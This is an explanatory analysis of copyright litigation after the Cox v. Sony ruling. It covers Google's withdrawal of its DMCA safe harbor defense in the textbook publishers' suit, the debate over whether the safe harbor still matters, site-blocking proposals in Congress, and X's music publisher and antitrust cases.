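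Google also argues that the universities, not the publishers, own the copyrights because professors wrote the textbooks as part of their jobs. TorrentFreak points out that the parties may never need to examine that argument in detail if the motion succeeds. If it fails, they may have to examine, for thousands of books, who employed the author and on what terms. Each book for which Google is right would reduce the possible damages.

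In his 2025 letter, Damle put the maximum damages for the trademark claim at $2 million for each mark that Google willfully infringed, or $200,000 if the infringement was not willful. Damages are counted per mark, not per book, and one publisher's name can appear on hundreds of covers, so the total could be much lower than for copyright. Google has raised fair use and innocent infringement as defenses. Cox does not help Google against this claim, because the publishers accuse it of infringing the trademarks itself, through the covers in its ads.

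## Why did Google drop its safe harbor defense?

In April 2026, shortly before it asked Judge Rochon to end the copyright claim, Google dropped its defense under the DMCA's safe harbor, the best-known legal protection for online services. Congress wrote the safe harbor for companies accused over their users' infringement, and it would have protected Google from damages if Google could show that it had dealt properly with piracy complaints. Google gave the Cox decision as its reason for dropping the defense. Cox was a victory for online services, and it made the safe harbor less useful to Google without making it any easier to qualify for.

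### What a company has to prove

Section 512 covers four activities: transmitting data, as Cox does; making temporary copies to speed up delivery; storing material for users, as a video site does; and linking to material elsewhere, as a search engine does. A company has to qualify for each activity separately. If it qualifies, a copyright owner cannot collect damages for infringement arising from that activity and can get only limited court orders, such as orders to take down particular material or close an account. The protection covers direct, contributory and vicarious copyright infringement but not trademark infringement, so it could not have helped Google with the publishers' trademark claim.

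Every company must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, tell its users about the policy, and reasonably implement it. The Act does not specify how many complaints make someone a repeat infringer, so courts examine what the company did in practice. Mass Law Blog's *Why Bother With the DMCA?* (2026) recounts that Cox had a written policy but lost the safe harbor because internal emails showed employees routinely reinstating customers they knew were infringing. A company must also accommodate "standard technical measures," meaning tools that copyright owners and online services have agreed on for identifying or protecting works. Goldman points out that no tool has ever qualified, so this condition has had no practical effect.

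Google relied on Section 512(d), which covers search engines, directories and other tools that direct users to material elsewhere. When a copyright owner sends a valid takedown notice identifying a link, the company must remove the link promptly. It does not have to search for infringement, but it must also remove a link without a notice if it knows that the material is infringing or knows facts that make this obvious (known as "red flag knowledge"). It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.

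Lawyers generally assume that 512(d) protects Google's search engine, but courts have seldom had to decide whether it does. Goldman listed five posts on the provision from more than twenty years of his blog, and only one reports a court applying it in a defendant's favor.

The safe harbor is an affirmative defense. The company has to raise it in its answer and prove most of the facts it depends on, and the other side can demand evidence about those facts. If the company fails to qualify, Section 512(l) prevents that failure from counting against its other defenses, including the defense that it did not infringe. Skipping one of the steps required for the safe harbor is also not grounds for a lawsuit by itself. Gelbooru, an image site, sued Google for not following the DMCA's procedure for restoring disputed material. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court dismissed the suit because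 the only penalty for skipping the procedure was the possible loss of the defense.

### From the October ruling to the May order

In 2025, before Google dropped its safe harbor defense, the publishers asked Rochon to strike it and seven other defenses. On October 29 she struck two and let six stand, including the safe harbor, Bloomberg Law reported.

Rochon was deciding only whether Google's answer, if true, described a company that could qualify for the safe harbor. She accepted that Google was a service provider with a tool for locating information because it wrote that it runs a platform for hundreds of thousands of merchants and operates a search engine. Google addressed the repeat infringer condition by citing its terms of service, its system for reporting violations and its removal of infringing content. That condition concerns closing accounts, but Goldman quotes nothing from Google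 about closing merchants' accounts.

To meet the safe harbor's condition about profit, Google pleaded that it gets no revenue from the merchants' sales. Goldman thought this argument was incomplete, and it is, because merchants pay Google for clicks. Google could have replied at trial that profit matters only if the company also controls the infringing activity, and that Rochon had already found that Google had no control over the sellers' websites. Google was therefore free to try to prove the defense, but it had yet to do most of the work of proving it.

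Google withdrew the defense less than six months later. On April 14, 2026, Magistrate Judge Barbara Moses noted that the company was going to give up the safe harbor because of the Cox ruling. TorrentFreak gives two dates for the amended answer that left the defense out, April 14 and April 21. The later date fits better, because on April 14 Moses described the withdrawal as still to come.

The publishers had meanwhile been trying to get the takedown notices that other copyright owners had sent to Google. Those notices were relevant to the safe harbor because one owner's complaints may not reveal that a seller is a repeat infringer. A seller named in one notice from McGraw Hill might have been named in ten more from publishers outside the case, and a company with a reasonable policy would count them all.

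In May a federal judge ruled that the withdrawal had made this request moot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). The judge relied on the rule in 512(l), under which failing to qualify for the safe harbor could not hurt Google's other defenses. Since Google was also no longer trying to qualify, the publishers did not need evidence about whether it had complied.

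### What the defense was worth after Cox

Suppose the publishers can prove only that Google knew about the pirate ads and kept running them. Before Cox, that could well have made Google liable, and the safe harbor was one of its few ways to avoid damages. That defense was not very reliable, because it requires prompt removal and a company that leaves ads up after valid notices has not met that requirement. After Cox, Google wins on the same facts without any safe harbor.

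If the plaintiffs prove inducement, the safe harbor would help Google only if it had also removed the ads promptly and enforced a reasonable policy against repeat infringers. Few companies encourage infringement and also take those steps. Justice Sotomayor made a similar point in a footnote to her opinion in Cox. She wrote that the safe harbor is not meant for a provider that promotes its service as friendly to infringement, because it requires the provider to reasonably implement a policy against repeat infringers.

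A company that induces infringement may still be able to qualify for the safe harbor. In *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), a case about file-sharing websites, the Ninth Circuit declined to rule this out, although the operator in that case did not qualify. The textbook case could have been a better example, because the publishers argue that building and placing an ad for a pirated book itself encourages infringement, and a company could do that automatically while also handling notices well. But the publishers are suing over ads for sellers they had already reported. If their account is accurate, Google fails the safe harbor's conditions for many of those ads. If Google did respond promptly, the publishers will struggle to prove that it intended the infringement.

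So Google gave up protection that mattered only in an unlikely combination of circumstances. To keep it, Google would have had to defend its treatment of merchants across the whole Shopping platform, including those that had never advertised a textbook. The publishers could have asked how many complaints each merchant had drawn, who decided to keep the account open, and why. Evidence like this had already hurt Cox, which lost the safe harbor because of emails about its repeat infringer policy. The same emails then helped the music companies portray Cox to a jury as a willful infringer.

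Jurors are not legally allowed to hold a failed safe harbor defense against the company, but they might find that difficult after days of evidence about ignored complaints. The same evidence could also help the publishers prove inducement. An employee's message explaining why a repeat infringer should stay might reveal a purpose that the notices alone do not.

The withdrawal does not keep out all such evidence, because the publishers still have their own notices and whatever Google had already handed over. Google may also want to tell a jury about its efforts against piracy, since Cox's efforts helped its case. The publishers would then have a good argument for being allowed to show how well Google's efforts worked, and a judge might let them ask for other owners' notices again.

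Dropping the defense was also a risk. If Rochon denies Google's motion and a jury finds inducement, Google will have no safe harbor to limit the damages, and it would need her permission to bring the defense back. The risk looks worth taking because the defense was unlikely to succeed in that situation.

The only recorded explanation for the withdrawal is the Cox decision. TorrentFreak infers from Google's choice that its lawyers thought Cox had weakened the safe harbor position of a defendant like Google. This is slightly imprecise, because the safe harbor conditions and Google's chances of meeting them were the same in April as in October, but Google had less to gain by meeting them. The withdrawal also kept the notices away from the publishers. Any competent lawyer would have foreseen that effect, but the idea that Google dropped the defense for that reason is also an inference.

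### Is the safe harbor obsolete?

If Google no longer needs the safe harbor in a case about hundreds of ignored notices, other companies may wonder why they should keep meeting its conditions. Within a week of the decision, *Justices' Cox Decision Fuels Debate Over DMCA's Relevance* (Moreno, 2026) reported that lawyers were arguing about how much the safe harbor still mattered.

Sotomayor had predicted the problem. In her account, Congress offered internet providers a bargain in 1998. If they took reasonable steps against infringement, they would not have to worry about liability for the infringement they failed to stop. Providers have a reason to accept that bargain only if they would otherwise risk liability. She gave the example of a customer who tells a store he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the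 store can sell him one without risking liability. Cox's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would no longer do anything under such a rule. Courts normally try to give every part of a statute some effect, and Sotomayor thought the majority had not done so.

Thomas answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability" and does not make anyone liable.

Thomas is right about the text, but he does not fully answer the music companies' objection that Congress would not have created a defense unless it believed the liability already existed. Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* makes the same point more bluntly, asking why a provider would need another defense if there is no liability to begin with.

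A possible answer is that Congress did not know how far secondary liability extended. Sotomayor herself wrote that its limits were unclear in 1998, when the internet was growing quickly. Congress could sensibly offer protection against a kind of liability that courts might later reject. That explains why the safe harbor exists, but it gives no one a reason to keep meeting its conditions once the Supreme Court has ruled out the liability.

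For companies that only provide internet access, Sotomayor's warning is close to accurate. They do not choose or store what their customers send, so a direct infringement claim against them is unlikely to succeed. The vicarious claim against Cox failed because it charged a flat monthly fee, which is common in the industry. Cutting off a paying customer also costs more than deleting a file. If any part of the DMCA system weakens, it will probably be access providers' policies on repeat infringers.

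Josh Bercu (2026) disputes even this, writing in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* that the decision "did not tell ISPs to ignore infringement." That is true, but Sotomayor's complaint was that the decision allows them to.

Some commentators extend the warning to every online service, which goes too far for companies that host or link to material. Mass Law Blog argues that a provider can now disregard takedown notices, red flag knowledge and repeat infringers as long as it does not induce infringement or tailor its service to it. CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* calls the result a new and much broader "non-inducement safe harbor," available to companies that "just do nothing."

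### Why a website might still honor notices

Cox concerned only contributory infringement. A website that stores a pirated song and sends it to visitors may still face a claim of direct infringement, which does not require intent. The safe harbor for stored material protects the site from that claim, but only if it removes the song when it receives a notice.

A website that sells advertising also risks liability for vicarious infringement. The safe harbor's condition about profit and control closely resembles the test for vicarious infringement, but in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Rochon's court, held that control under the safe harbor requires "something more" than the ability to remove or block material. A site that complied with takedown notices could therefore be vicariously liable under the ordinary test and still escape damages under Section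 512. This may now be the safe harbor's most valuable protection for a large website.

Ignored notices can also support a claim of inducement when there is other evidence of intent, as the lack of filters did in *Grokster*. A site with an ambiguous advertisement or an internal email that hints at intent would be in a much worse position if it had also ignored every complaint. Removing files on notice is an easy way for a site to show that it does not mean to encourage infringement.

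Services with users abroad also have to consider foreign law. The European Union's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content, including infringing copies, only if the host acts promptly once it knows about the content. It also requires hosts to accept notices electronically, and regulators can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for violations. A company could remove a file in Europe and leave it up in the United States, but it would not save much because it would still need the staff and software to receive and judge notices.

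Another reason for caution is that a company cannot comply with the safe harbor's conditions retroactively. It can choose in each lawsuit whether to raise the defense, as Google did. But if it stopped honoring notices in 2026 and a court found it directly or vicariously liable in 2029, it would have no protection for the infringement in between. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each work, so a company with a large website would need to be very confident in its other defenses to take that risk.

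Even so, U.S. law does not require companies to honor notices. A small company with no foreign business and no advertising might reasonably decide that the system is not worth the trouble. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress hold oversight hearings to find out whether companies stop complying. This is sensible because both Sotomayor's warning and the replies to it are predictions about how companies will behave.

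### Proposals in Congress

Companies also risk stricter rules from Congress if many of them refuse to honor notices. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could define material contribution in the Copyright Act, specify how much knowledge or intent contributory infringement requires, or make some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory. The last would be the biggest change, because companies now have to meet those conditions only if they want the defense.

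Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, appeared before the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee on May 12, 2026. Donaldson (2026), in *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*, reports that Senator Mazie Hirono asked her whether Cox had altered the balance struck in the DMCA. Perlmutter answered that it had left "a bit of a hole in the law." She suggested it might be time to write contributory infringement into the statute or to deal directly with infringement on online services.

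Perlmutter seems to have been raising an idea rather than presenting a plan. Her written statement, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), lists five priorities ripe for legislation, which do not include contributory infringement. Complete Music Update (2026) expects the music industry to support such a law and technology companies to oppose it, and doubts that President Trump would back it. The Association of Research Libraries, in *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*, notes that a library coalition filed briefs supporting Cox, and says that it would probably oppose this kind of legislation.

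One of Perlmutter's written priorities has better prospects. She wants courts to be able to order internet providers to block foreign websites mainly dedicated to infringement, without deciding whether the providers did anything wrong and without making them pay damages. At the hearing she said the "time is right" for such a law, according to *US copyright chief backs Congress' site-blocking proposal to counter piracy* (Robertson, 2026). A bill for this purpose, the Block BEARD Act, has Senate sponsors from both parties: Thom Tillis, Adam Schiff, Christopher Coons and Marsha Blackburn, according to Legis1.

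The idea is older than Cox. In October 2023, Perlmutter's office sent six senators a letter on the use of such orders abroad. But Cox strengthened the case for it. Section 512 already mentions orders requiring an access provider to block a particular foreign site, but on the usual reading, a copyright owner needs an infringement claim against the provider to get one. Cox made those claims much harder to bring. A copyright owner would not need one to get an order that does not depend on the provider's fault.

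At a House hearing on June 30, 2026, law professor Viswanathan (2026) argued in *Witness Testimony* that Cox makes it difficult to pursue companies that foster infringement, and proposed site blocking as a balanced alternative. She sits on the academic advisory board of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, but testified on her own behalf. IIPLA's *Congressional Hearing Highlights Urgent Need to Modernize U.S. Copyright Law* describes members of both parties as concerned that the DMCA needs revision.

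Site blocking would fill only part of the gap. It might help the textbook publishers against sellers in Vietnam or Morocco whose websites offer little besides pirated books, because an American court could make those sites hard to reach even if the publishers could not collect a judgment from their owners. But the orders Perlmutter described would require internet providers to block sites devoted to piracy. They would not require Google to take down an ad, or require a website with mostly lawful content to answer a takedown notice.

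## How did X use the ruling against the music publishers?

X and the music publishers disagreed about how quickly and how strictly X had to act on takedown notices for users' videos that contained songs. On March 27, 2026, two days after the Cox decision, X told Aleta Trauger, a federal judge in Nashville, that the ruling had ended the publishers' only remaining claim. The publishers rewrote the claim to allege that X and its owner, Elon Musk, had encouraged the infringement. X asked Trauger to dismiss the new version too. In July both sides dropped the case, apparently before she had ruled.

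### A platform without music licenses

Seventeen music publishers, including companies owned by Universal, Sony and Warner, sued X in June 2023. Music publishers control compositions, the words and music of songs, while record companies usually control the recordings. Putting a song in a video requires the publisher's permission, called a synchronization license, and usually the record company's as well. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat have all made licensing deals with the music industry. X has not, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Elon Musk's X seizes on Supreme Court's landmark Cox ruling*.

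The publishers sued over about 1,700 songs and asked for more than $250 million. That matches the statutory maximum for willful infringement, which is $150,000 per song, or $255 million for 1,700 songs.

The music publishers' trade group, the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), had been sending the company, then called Twitter, a batch of infringement notices every week since December 2021. By the time of the suit, the notices covered more than 300,000 posts. The publishers complained that Twitter often took weeks to remove a post, sometimes more than a month, though they did not say it ignored every notice. They also alleged that it suspended few of the users who kept infringing, and almost none of those with large followings and "verified" accounts, a status users can get by paying a monthly fee.

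### What survived in 2024

Judge Trauger narrowed the suit on March 5, 2024, in a *Memorandum* (2024) for the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee. She dismissed the direct infringement claim because users, not X, posted the videos. She dismissed the vicarious infringement claim because X could not supervise how users made their posts or whether they got permission. X could only decide afterwards whether to take a post down.

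She also rejected the broadest version of the contributory claim. The publishers had complained that X made it easy to upload pirated videos and earned money from the ads around them. Trauger answered that X did the same for lawful videos, and that it had no duty to make its service worse for everyone in order to frustrate the people who misused it. But she let the publishers proceed on three practices:

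1. X allegedly enforced its copyright rules less strictly against users who paid for verified status.
2. X allegedly took far too long to act on valid takedown notices, or ignored them.
3. X allegedly failed to take reasonable steps against severe repeat infringers.

The suit still threatened X after these cuts, as Goldman noted in the title of *Twitter Narrows, But Doesn't Completely Avoid, a Dangerous Copyright Lawsuit*. Trauger was applying the law of the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Tennessee, and that law recognized material contribution much as *Gershwin* did.

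### The three practices under the Cox test

The publishers never argued that X was tailored to infringement. That argument would have been implausible, since hundreds of millions of people use the site to talk about news, sports and other subjects. Under Cox, then, each practice has to amount to inducement.

The claim about repeat infringers fails. Trauger relied on *BMG v. Cox*, the Fourth Circuit's 2018 decision in a music company's earlier suit against Cox. She cited it for the rule that a company can be liable for continuing to serve particular customers it knows are infringing. The Supreme Court has now rejected that rule in *Cox v. Sony*.

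The claim about slow removal is almost as weak, because under Cox it is not enough that a company knew about infringement and did too little to stop it. But Trauger had attached a condition that brings this claim closer to the new test: X could be liable if it stretched out its delays "in order to make the platform a more attractive tool to infringers." A company that delayed for that reason would intend the infringement, as Cox requires. The publishers would still need to show a specific act of encouragement, and a backlog would not count as one. An order to staff to leave pirated videos up because they drew viewers might, but nobody has publicly described such an order at X.

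The publishers' strongest allegation was that X sold leniency to verified users. Trauger called it "particularly striking" and said that selling leniency could be one of the "affirmative steps taken to foster infringement" that the Supreme Court had described in *Grokster*. X overstated its case when it later argued that *Cox* had removed the legal basis for the claims about all three practices. Trauger discussed all three under material contribution, but she justified the first two partly in the language of *Grokster*, which *Cox* did not overrule.

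X's facts were more favorable than Cox's. According to X's June brief (X Corp., 2026), the publishers alleged in their own complaint that ordinary users got six strikes and verified users nine. Cox gave its subscribers thirteen. Cox also considered customers' monthly payments when deciding whether to cut them off, and the Supreme Court still found no inducement.

Cox quietly went easy on good customers, while X sold verified status as a product. If X had advertised the three extra strikes as a benefit, it would have been selling something close to permission to infringe, and the claim would probably have survived the Cox ruling. X said the publishers did not allege that it had encouraged verified users to infringe. Users who did not know about the extra strikes could hardly have taken them as encouragement.

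### From the March notice to the June motion

The Supreme Court ruled just after the publishers had finished collecting evidence for a legal theory that the ruling eliminated. X had handed over nearly 150,000 pages, the two sides had taken 21 depositions, and expert reports were due on April 10. The trial was to begin in February 2027. Trauger, like Judge Rochon in Google's case, had refused to pause the proceedings until the justices ruled.

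X Corp.'s *Notice of Supreme Court Decision and Request for a Status Conference* (2026), filed on March 27, asked Judge Trauger for a meeting. X said that both sides were about to spend millions of dollars on lawyers and experts over questions that Cox had made irrelevant. It planned to ask for judgment on the pleadings, as Google did three weeks later, or for Trauger to reconsider her 2024 ruling. X also quoted Justice Sotomayor's criticism that the majority would let a provider serve every infringer who wanted service "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement." Her criticism accurately describes what the law now allows, and X used it that way.

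The publishers replied four days later, in Concord Music Group's *Response to Request for a Status Conference* (2026). They agreed to pause the case but did not agree that the Cox ruling had ended it, and they pointed out that Cox the company was "an Internet access provider." They said they might amend their complaint or make their own request for Trauger to reconsider the 2024 ruling, which could have revived the claims she had dismissed. According to X, they decided not to make that request.

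The publishers filed the amended complaint on May 11. It is under seal because it draws on X's internal documents and its witnesses' testimony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Elon Musk's X moves to dismiss music publishers' $250M+ copyright lawsuit* (2026), so most public information about it comes from X's reply and press reports. The publishers now called their claim one for inducement, so X could not argue, as Google had, that the word was missing, and had to argue instead that the facts in the new complaint did not support that claim.

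X pointed out that the publishers had changed their theory. In 2023 they had told Trauger that inducement and material contribution were separate theories and that they did not need to prove inducement. Plaintiffs may change theories when the law changes, so this did not count against them legally. But it suggests that they did not see X as a company that encouraged piracy when they first drew up their case.

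X filed its renewed motion to dismiss on June 11. It asked Trauger to read the complaint more skeptically than usual because the publishers had already been through the evidence. "If Plaintiffs truly had evidence of inducement, they would have found it by now," X Corp. wrote. It cited a decision from an appeals court in Boston, which does not bind a judge in Nashville. The reasoning is fair, though, because the publishers had seen X's files and could not argue, as plaintiffs can at the start of a case, that the proof was in documents they had yet to see.

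The publishers' case had grown since 2023. Their notices now covered more than 500,000 posts, and they were suing over more than 2,000 songs. They asked for up to $150,000 per song, for a maximum of more than $300 million. If a jury did not find the infringement willful, the award for 2,000 songs would ordinarily be between $1.5 million and $60 million.

### Did X promote pirated music?

X Corp. began by describing the companies that courts have held liable for inducement. Nearly all ran file-sharing services. They tried to attract former Napster users and published lists or tutorials featuring copyrighted songs and films, and at least 90 percent of what their users shared was infringing. The figure was about 97 percent for Grokster and 98.8 percent for LimeWire, a later program.

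The publishers had alleged that infringing posts on X drew more than 8.5 billion views over several years. X pointed to an outside estimate that its videos drew 8.3 billion views a day in 2024. At that rate over three years, the posts in the complaint would account for about one video view in a thousand. The true share of pirated music is probably higher, because the publishers can only count what they found, but it is plainly far below LimeWire's.

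These percentages are better evidence on tailoring than on inducement. The Cox test treats the two as separate grounds, and a company can encourage infringement even if people mostly use its service lawfully. If Musk had told his followers to upload the week's new albums, X could have been liable for the uploads that followed, even if they were a tiny part of its traffic. The publishers therefore needed to find specific acts of encouragement to show inducement.

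*Elon Musk's DMCA dissing tweets did not induce copyright infringement* (Complete Music Update, 2026) reports part of the publishers' argument, which started with X's business. The publishers argued that X knows people expect to use music on social media, "actively promotes the use of commercial music on its platform," and has chosen not to buy licenses. They concluded that X must intend its users to infringe, since users have no lawful way to do what X encourages.

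The publishers' argument would be a good one if X had invited people to add hit songs to their videos, but X Corp. said that it had promoted conversation about music. One of the posts the publishers quoted came from someone who liked to "talk about music all day." X's internal documents also helped its case more than the publishers had hoped. In them, employees recommended getting a license so that X could offer new features, such as suggesting songs to people writing posts. They complained that without one X had to keep removing content and suspending accounts, and they noted that users had "witnessed punishment" for infringement. Employees would have had less reason to complain about this if X had wanted its users to pirate music.

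Musk had also urged musicians to post on X. He recommended that Taylor Swift put "some music or concert videos directly on the X platform," and he told the singer Grimes that he hoped many others would post their music videos. X said he was encouraging artists to share their own work lawfully. That answer is not entirely safe, because a performer might not control the composition in a concert video, and X had no license from the publishers who did. But nothing in these posts suggests that Musk was thinking about publishing rights or hoping that performers would violate them.

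### Advice to users

The publishers alleged that Musk had told users how to keep infringing videos up after copyright owners had them removed. According to X Corp., the evidence was a single eleven-word reply to a user. She had complained that copyright holders were acting dishonestly when they reported her, that she made no money from the videos she shared, and that she could not tell they were copyrighted. Musk suggested that she "consider turning on subscriptions."

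Subscriptions on X let users put posts behind a paywall. The publishers read Musk's reply as a hint that copyright owners would be less likely to notice the videos there, and some people who replied to him seem to have suspected the same. X read it as an answer to her complaint about money. X also noted that its rules allow users to charge only for material they have the right to sell, and that turning on subscriptions would not change how it handled takedown notices. The last point is true but doesn't address the publishers' argument that there would be fewer notices to handle.

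Of all the publishers' evidence, this reply looks most like a specific act, because Musk was answering a particular person who had just told him that her videos drew copyright complaints. But the reply is very ambiguous, and a new Supreme Court decision gave X support on that point. In *Hikma v. Amarin*, a patent case decided on June 4, a week before X filed, the justices held that inducement requires active steps and cannot be based on vague language plus speculation about how people will act on it. They relied on both Cox and *Grokster*, so there is little doubt that the rule applies to copyright.

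The publishers would have gained little even if a jury had accepted their reading. Under *Grokster*, a company is liable for the infringement that results from its encouragement. One reply to one user might have led to her later videos and perhaps those of a few people who read it, but it could not easily explain infringements of 2,000 songs, many of which the publishers had reported before Musk bought the company.

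The publishers also argued that X had told users they could infringe without losing their accounts. In the versions of those statements that X submitted, the company said it might ask people to remove infringing content and would suspend them for "pirating / egregious illegal behavior." A user could fairly infer that they would not lose their account over a first or accidental offense, but could hardly infer that X wanted them to infringe.

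### "Overzealous DMCA"

As evidence against X, the publishers alleged that Musk had called the DMCA a "plague on humanity." His sentence was "Overzealous DMCA is a plague on humanity," and X made the omission of "overzealous" a central point of its reply. Musk was responding to news of a bill by Senator Josh Hawley to cap copyright at 56 years, and had just written that copyright law goes "absurdly far beyond protecting the original creator."

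The publishers made a mistake by leaving out the word. The omission turned criticism of how people use the DMCA into an attack on the law itself, and it let X accuse them of misleading the court. It probably made no difference to the legal result, because someone can despise the DMCA without wanting anyone to pirate a song. X also cited another post, in which Musk condemned "weaponization" of the DMCA but said that reasonable takedown requests "will always be supported."

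The timing is also a problem for the publishers, though X did not raise it. Hawley announced his bill in May 2022, and Musk did not take over Twitter until that October. If Musk posted his comment soon after the announcement, he was speaking as a critic with a pending offer to buy the company, not on its behalf.

X also answered that Cox's employees had said worse and Cox had still won. The head of Cox's copyright enforcement had written to his team, "F the dmca!!!" Another executive jokingly apologized for being "Paranoid Panda" and asked colleagues to stop sending such emails, because they would look bad in court if someone sued. A third message, apparently about the flood of notices, read "WE NEED TO CAP THESE SUCKERS!" The music companies had used these emails to persuade a jury that Cox held copyright law in contempt. X argued that Musk's posts were tamer than the emails, even with the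 word "overzealous" left out of the posts.

X's comparison of Musk's posts with the emails of Cox's managers adds less to its argument than X claimed. Musk's posts were tamer, but Cox's subscribers never saw the emails, so the emails could not have encouraged them to do anything. They were evidence only of what Cox's managers thought. Musk writes to more than 200 million followers, many of whom can post videos on the service he owns. A polite public invitation to infringe would be much stronger evidence of inducement than any number of obscene internal emails. X should have won this part of the argument because Musk's posts contained no such invitation.

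The publishers could still have asked Trauger to consider the extra strikes, the slow removals, the lack of licenses and the posts together. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court let weaker evidence, such as the companies' failure to filter, support stronger evidence. X tried to block this approach by citing a May 8 order in the textbook publishers' suit, apparently the one that excused Google from handing over other owners' notices. The judge wrote in that order that flaws in a company's DMCA policy matter only to the safe harbor. The order was about what evidence Google had to produce, and the judge's statement is hard to reconcile with *Grokster*. But the stronger evidence in *Grokster* included messages aimed at Napster's users, and the publishers had nothing comparable, at least in public.

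### Does it matter that X hosts the videos?

Cox only carried its subscribers' data, while X stores the videos on its own servers, plays them to anyone who asks, recommends them and sells advertising around them. To many people, this makes X look far more responsible for infringement than Cox. The RIAA said soon after the ruling that it should matter only to companies that do not "copy, host, distribute or publish infringing material," according to Complete Music Update's *X says Cox ruling means music publishers' copyright litigation must now be* (2026).

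Hosting matters most to a claim of direct infringement, and the publishers had lost theirs in 2024. They had argued that X publicly performed their songs by transmitting them. They relied on *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that Aereo, which streamed television broadcasts to subscribers, was itself performing the programs. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, Judge Trauger wrote that X was "more like a telephone company." She distinguished it from Aereo because Aereo had taken the programs from the broadcasters, whereas X's users chose and posted the songs.

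The comparison to a telephone company is strained, because a telephone company does not record a call, play it to strangers for years and recommend it to people who might like it. But Trauger's main point was about who starts the infringement, and storing a video does not change who posted it. She did not decide whether X infringes the separate right to make copies when it stores a video, because the publishers had based their claim only on the right to perform a work publicly. Most courts would require some deliberate act by the company for a claim over copying too.

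A host's better knowledge of each file would have helped the publishers' contributory infringement claim under the old law, and perhaps under Justice Sotomayor's approach. It does not help much under Justice Thomas's test, because X could know everything about a video and be able to delete it immediately without wanting anyone to post it.

The publishers might have had a better argument about recommendations, because X's software actively shows people videos. The textbook publishers make a similar point about Google's ads. But Google assembles an ad solely to sell the pirated book, while X's software recommends a video with a song in it by the same formula as any other video. Trauger had already called such features unremarkable, and Cox gave her no reason to change her mind.

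A platform that supplies the music itself can still be sued for direct infringement. Eight Mile Style, a publisher of Eminem's songs, sued Meta over the searchable music libraries on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v Meta Platforms Inc et al* (2026) reports that a judge let the direct infringement claim go ahead. X has no such library, but the features its employees had proposed, such as suggested songs, could have exposed it to the same kind of claim if it had launched them without a license. X was safer from liability because it did less to help its users find music, even though they kept posting it.

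For the same reason, Cox is unlikely to lead other platforms to drop their licenses. They want to offer songs to their users, and the ruling does not protect a company that does so without permission.

### The antitrust suit in Texas

X and the publishers paused the Nashville case in June 2025 to negotiate, and by November they reported substantial progress toward a written settlement. The talks then collapsed. On January 9, 2026, X sued the NMPA and 18 publishers in federal court in Dallas, accusing them of violating antitrust law.

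X alleged that the publishers, who are supposed to compete with one another, had agreed not to deal with it separately, so that it would have to license songs from all of them at inflated prices or face a barrage of takedown notices. Bloomberg Government's *X's Antitrust Suit Targets Common Music-Industry Copyright Moves* (2026) reports X's claims that NMPA members own more than 90 percent of musical compositions in the United States, that their notices had forced it to suspend more than 50,000 users, and that Twitch and Roblox had bought licenses after similar campaigns.

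X had raised part of this in Nashville. In a 2025 filing, quoted in TorrentFreak's *X vs. Music Publishers*, it said the NMPA's purpose was "to inflict maximum pain on X's business" until X agreed to buy licenses. X later quoted a message, sent before the notices began, warning that the notices would "quickly turn many of your most popular users into repeat infringers." The message does sound like a threat, but it is also a fairly accurate description of what happens when popular users keep posting unlicensed songs and the owners report them.

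Outside experts disagreed about the suit. Dan Lifschitz, a music lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that it looked more like a "grand gesture" than a valid legal claim, because nothing X described was unusual in music licensing. The antitrust professor John Newman thought the suit had a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. In his view, competitors who combine their power to get better terms can break the law even if each tool they use is legal. Kristelia García, who teaches music law, asked what else the publishers could do about infringing posts.

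The publishers moved to dismiss on April 2, in the National Music Publishers' Association's *Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026). They called the suit retaliation for the Nashville case, as Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers tell judge X's antitrust lawsuit is 'retaliation'* reported, and made three main arguments:

- X had not named one occasion on which it asked a publisher for an individual license and the publisher refused. Warner Chappell had offered an experimental license in May 2021, and by the publishers' account it was Twitter that turned this down.
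- The alleged conspiracy rested largely on the word "we" in a letter that the NMPA's president, David Israelite, sent in October 2021. He had warned of takedown notices and offered to discuss a partnership.
- X had not suffered the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. The publishers do not compete with X, and X did not allege that any one of them had monopoly power.

The first argument was probably the most damaging, because a company that says its suppliers refuse to deal with it individually should be able to identify a refusal. Newman, who took the suit seriously, also noted that X was not paying for any license and had not shown that it wanted to.

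The Cox ruling also made X's position in Dallas a little awkward. Takedown notices put pressure on a website because ignoring them can be expensive, but X was arguing in Nashville that it could ignore them without becoming liable for contributory infringement. If X was right, the publishers had lost much of the power it accused them of abusing, although X could still have sought damages over the users it had already suspended.

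### How both cases ended

On July 16, 2026, X and the publishers asked the Nashville court to dismiss the copyright suit and the Dallas court to dismiss the antitrust suit, both with prejudice. Brittain (2026) reported in *Musk's X, Major Labels End Dispute Over Music on Social-Media Platform* that neither the companies nor the NMPA immediately responded to questions, including whether they had settled. Some news reports, including Engadget's *X and music publishers quietly settle opposing lawsuits*, nevertheless described a settlement.

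The two sides probably made a deal of some kind, since opponents rarely drop two lawsuits on the same day by coincidence. The terms are unknown. X may have paid the publishers for past use of their songs, or each side may have dropped its case in return for the other doing the same. As of July 20, nobody had announced a license, according to Complete Music Update's *As the music publishers drop their big copyright lawsuit against X* (2026). The publishers had wanted a license all along. During the 2025 talks, the NMPA said it hoped for payment for past uses and licensing in the future.

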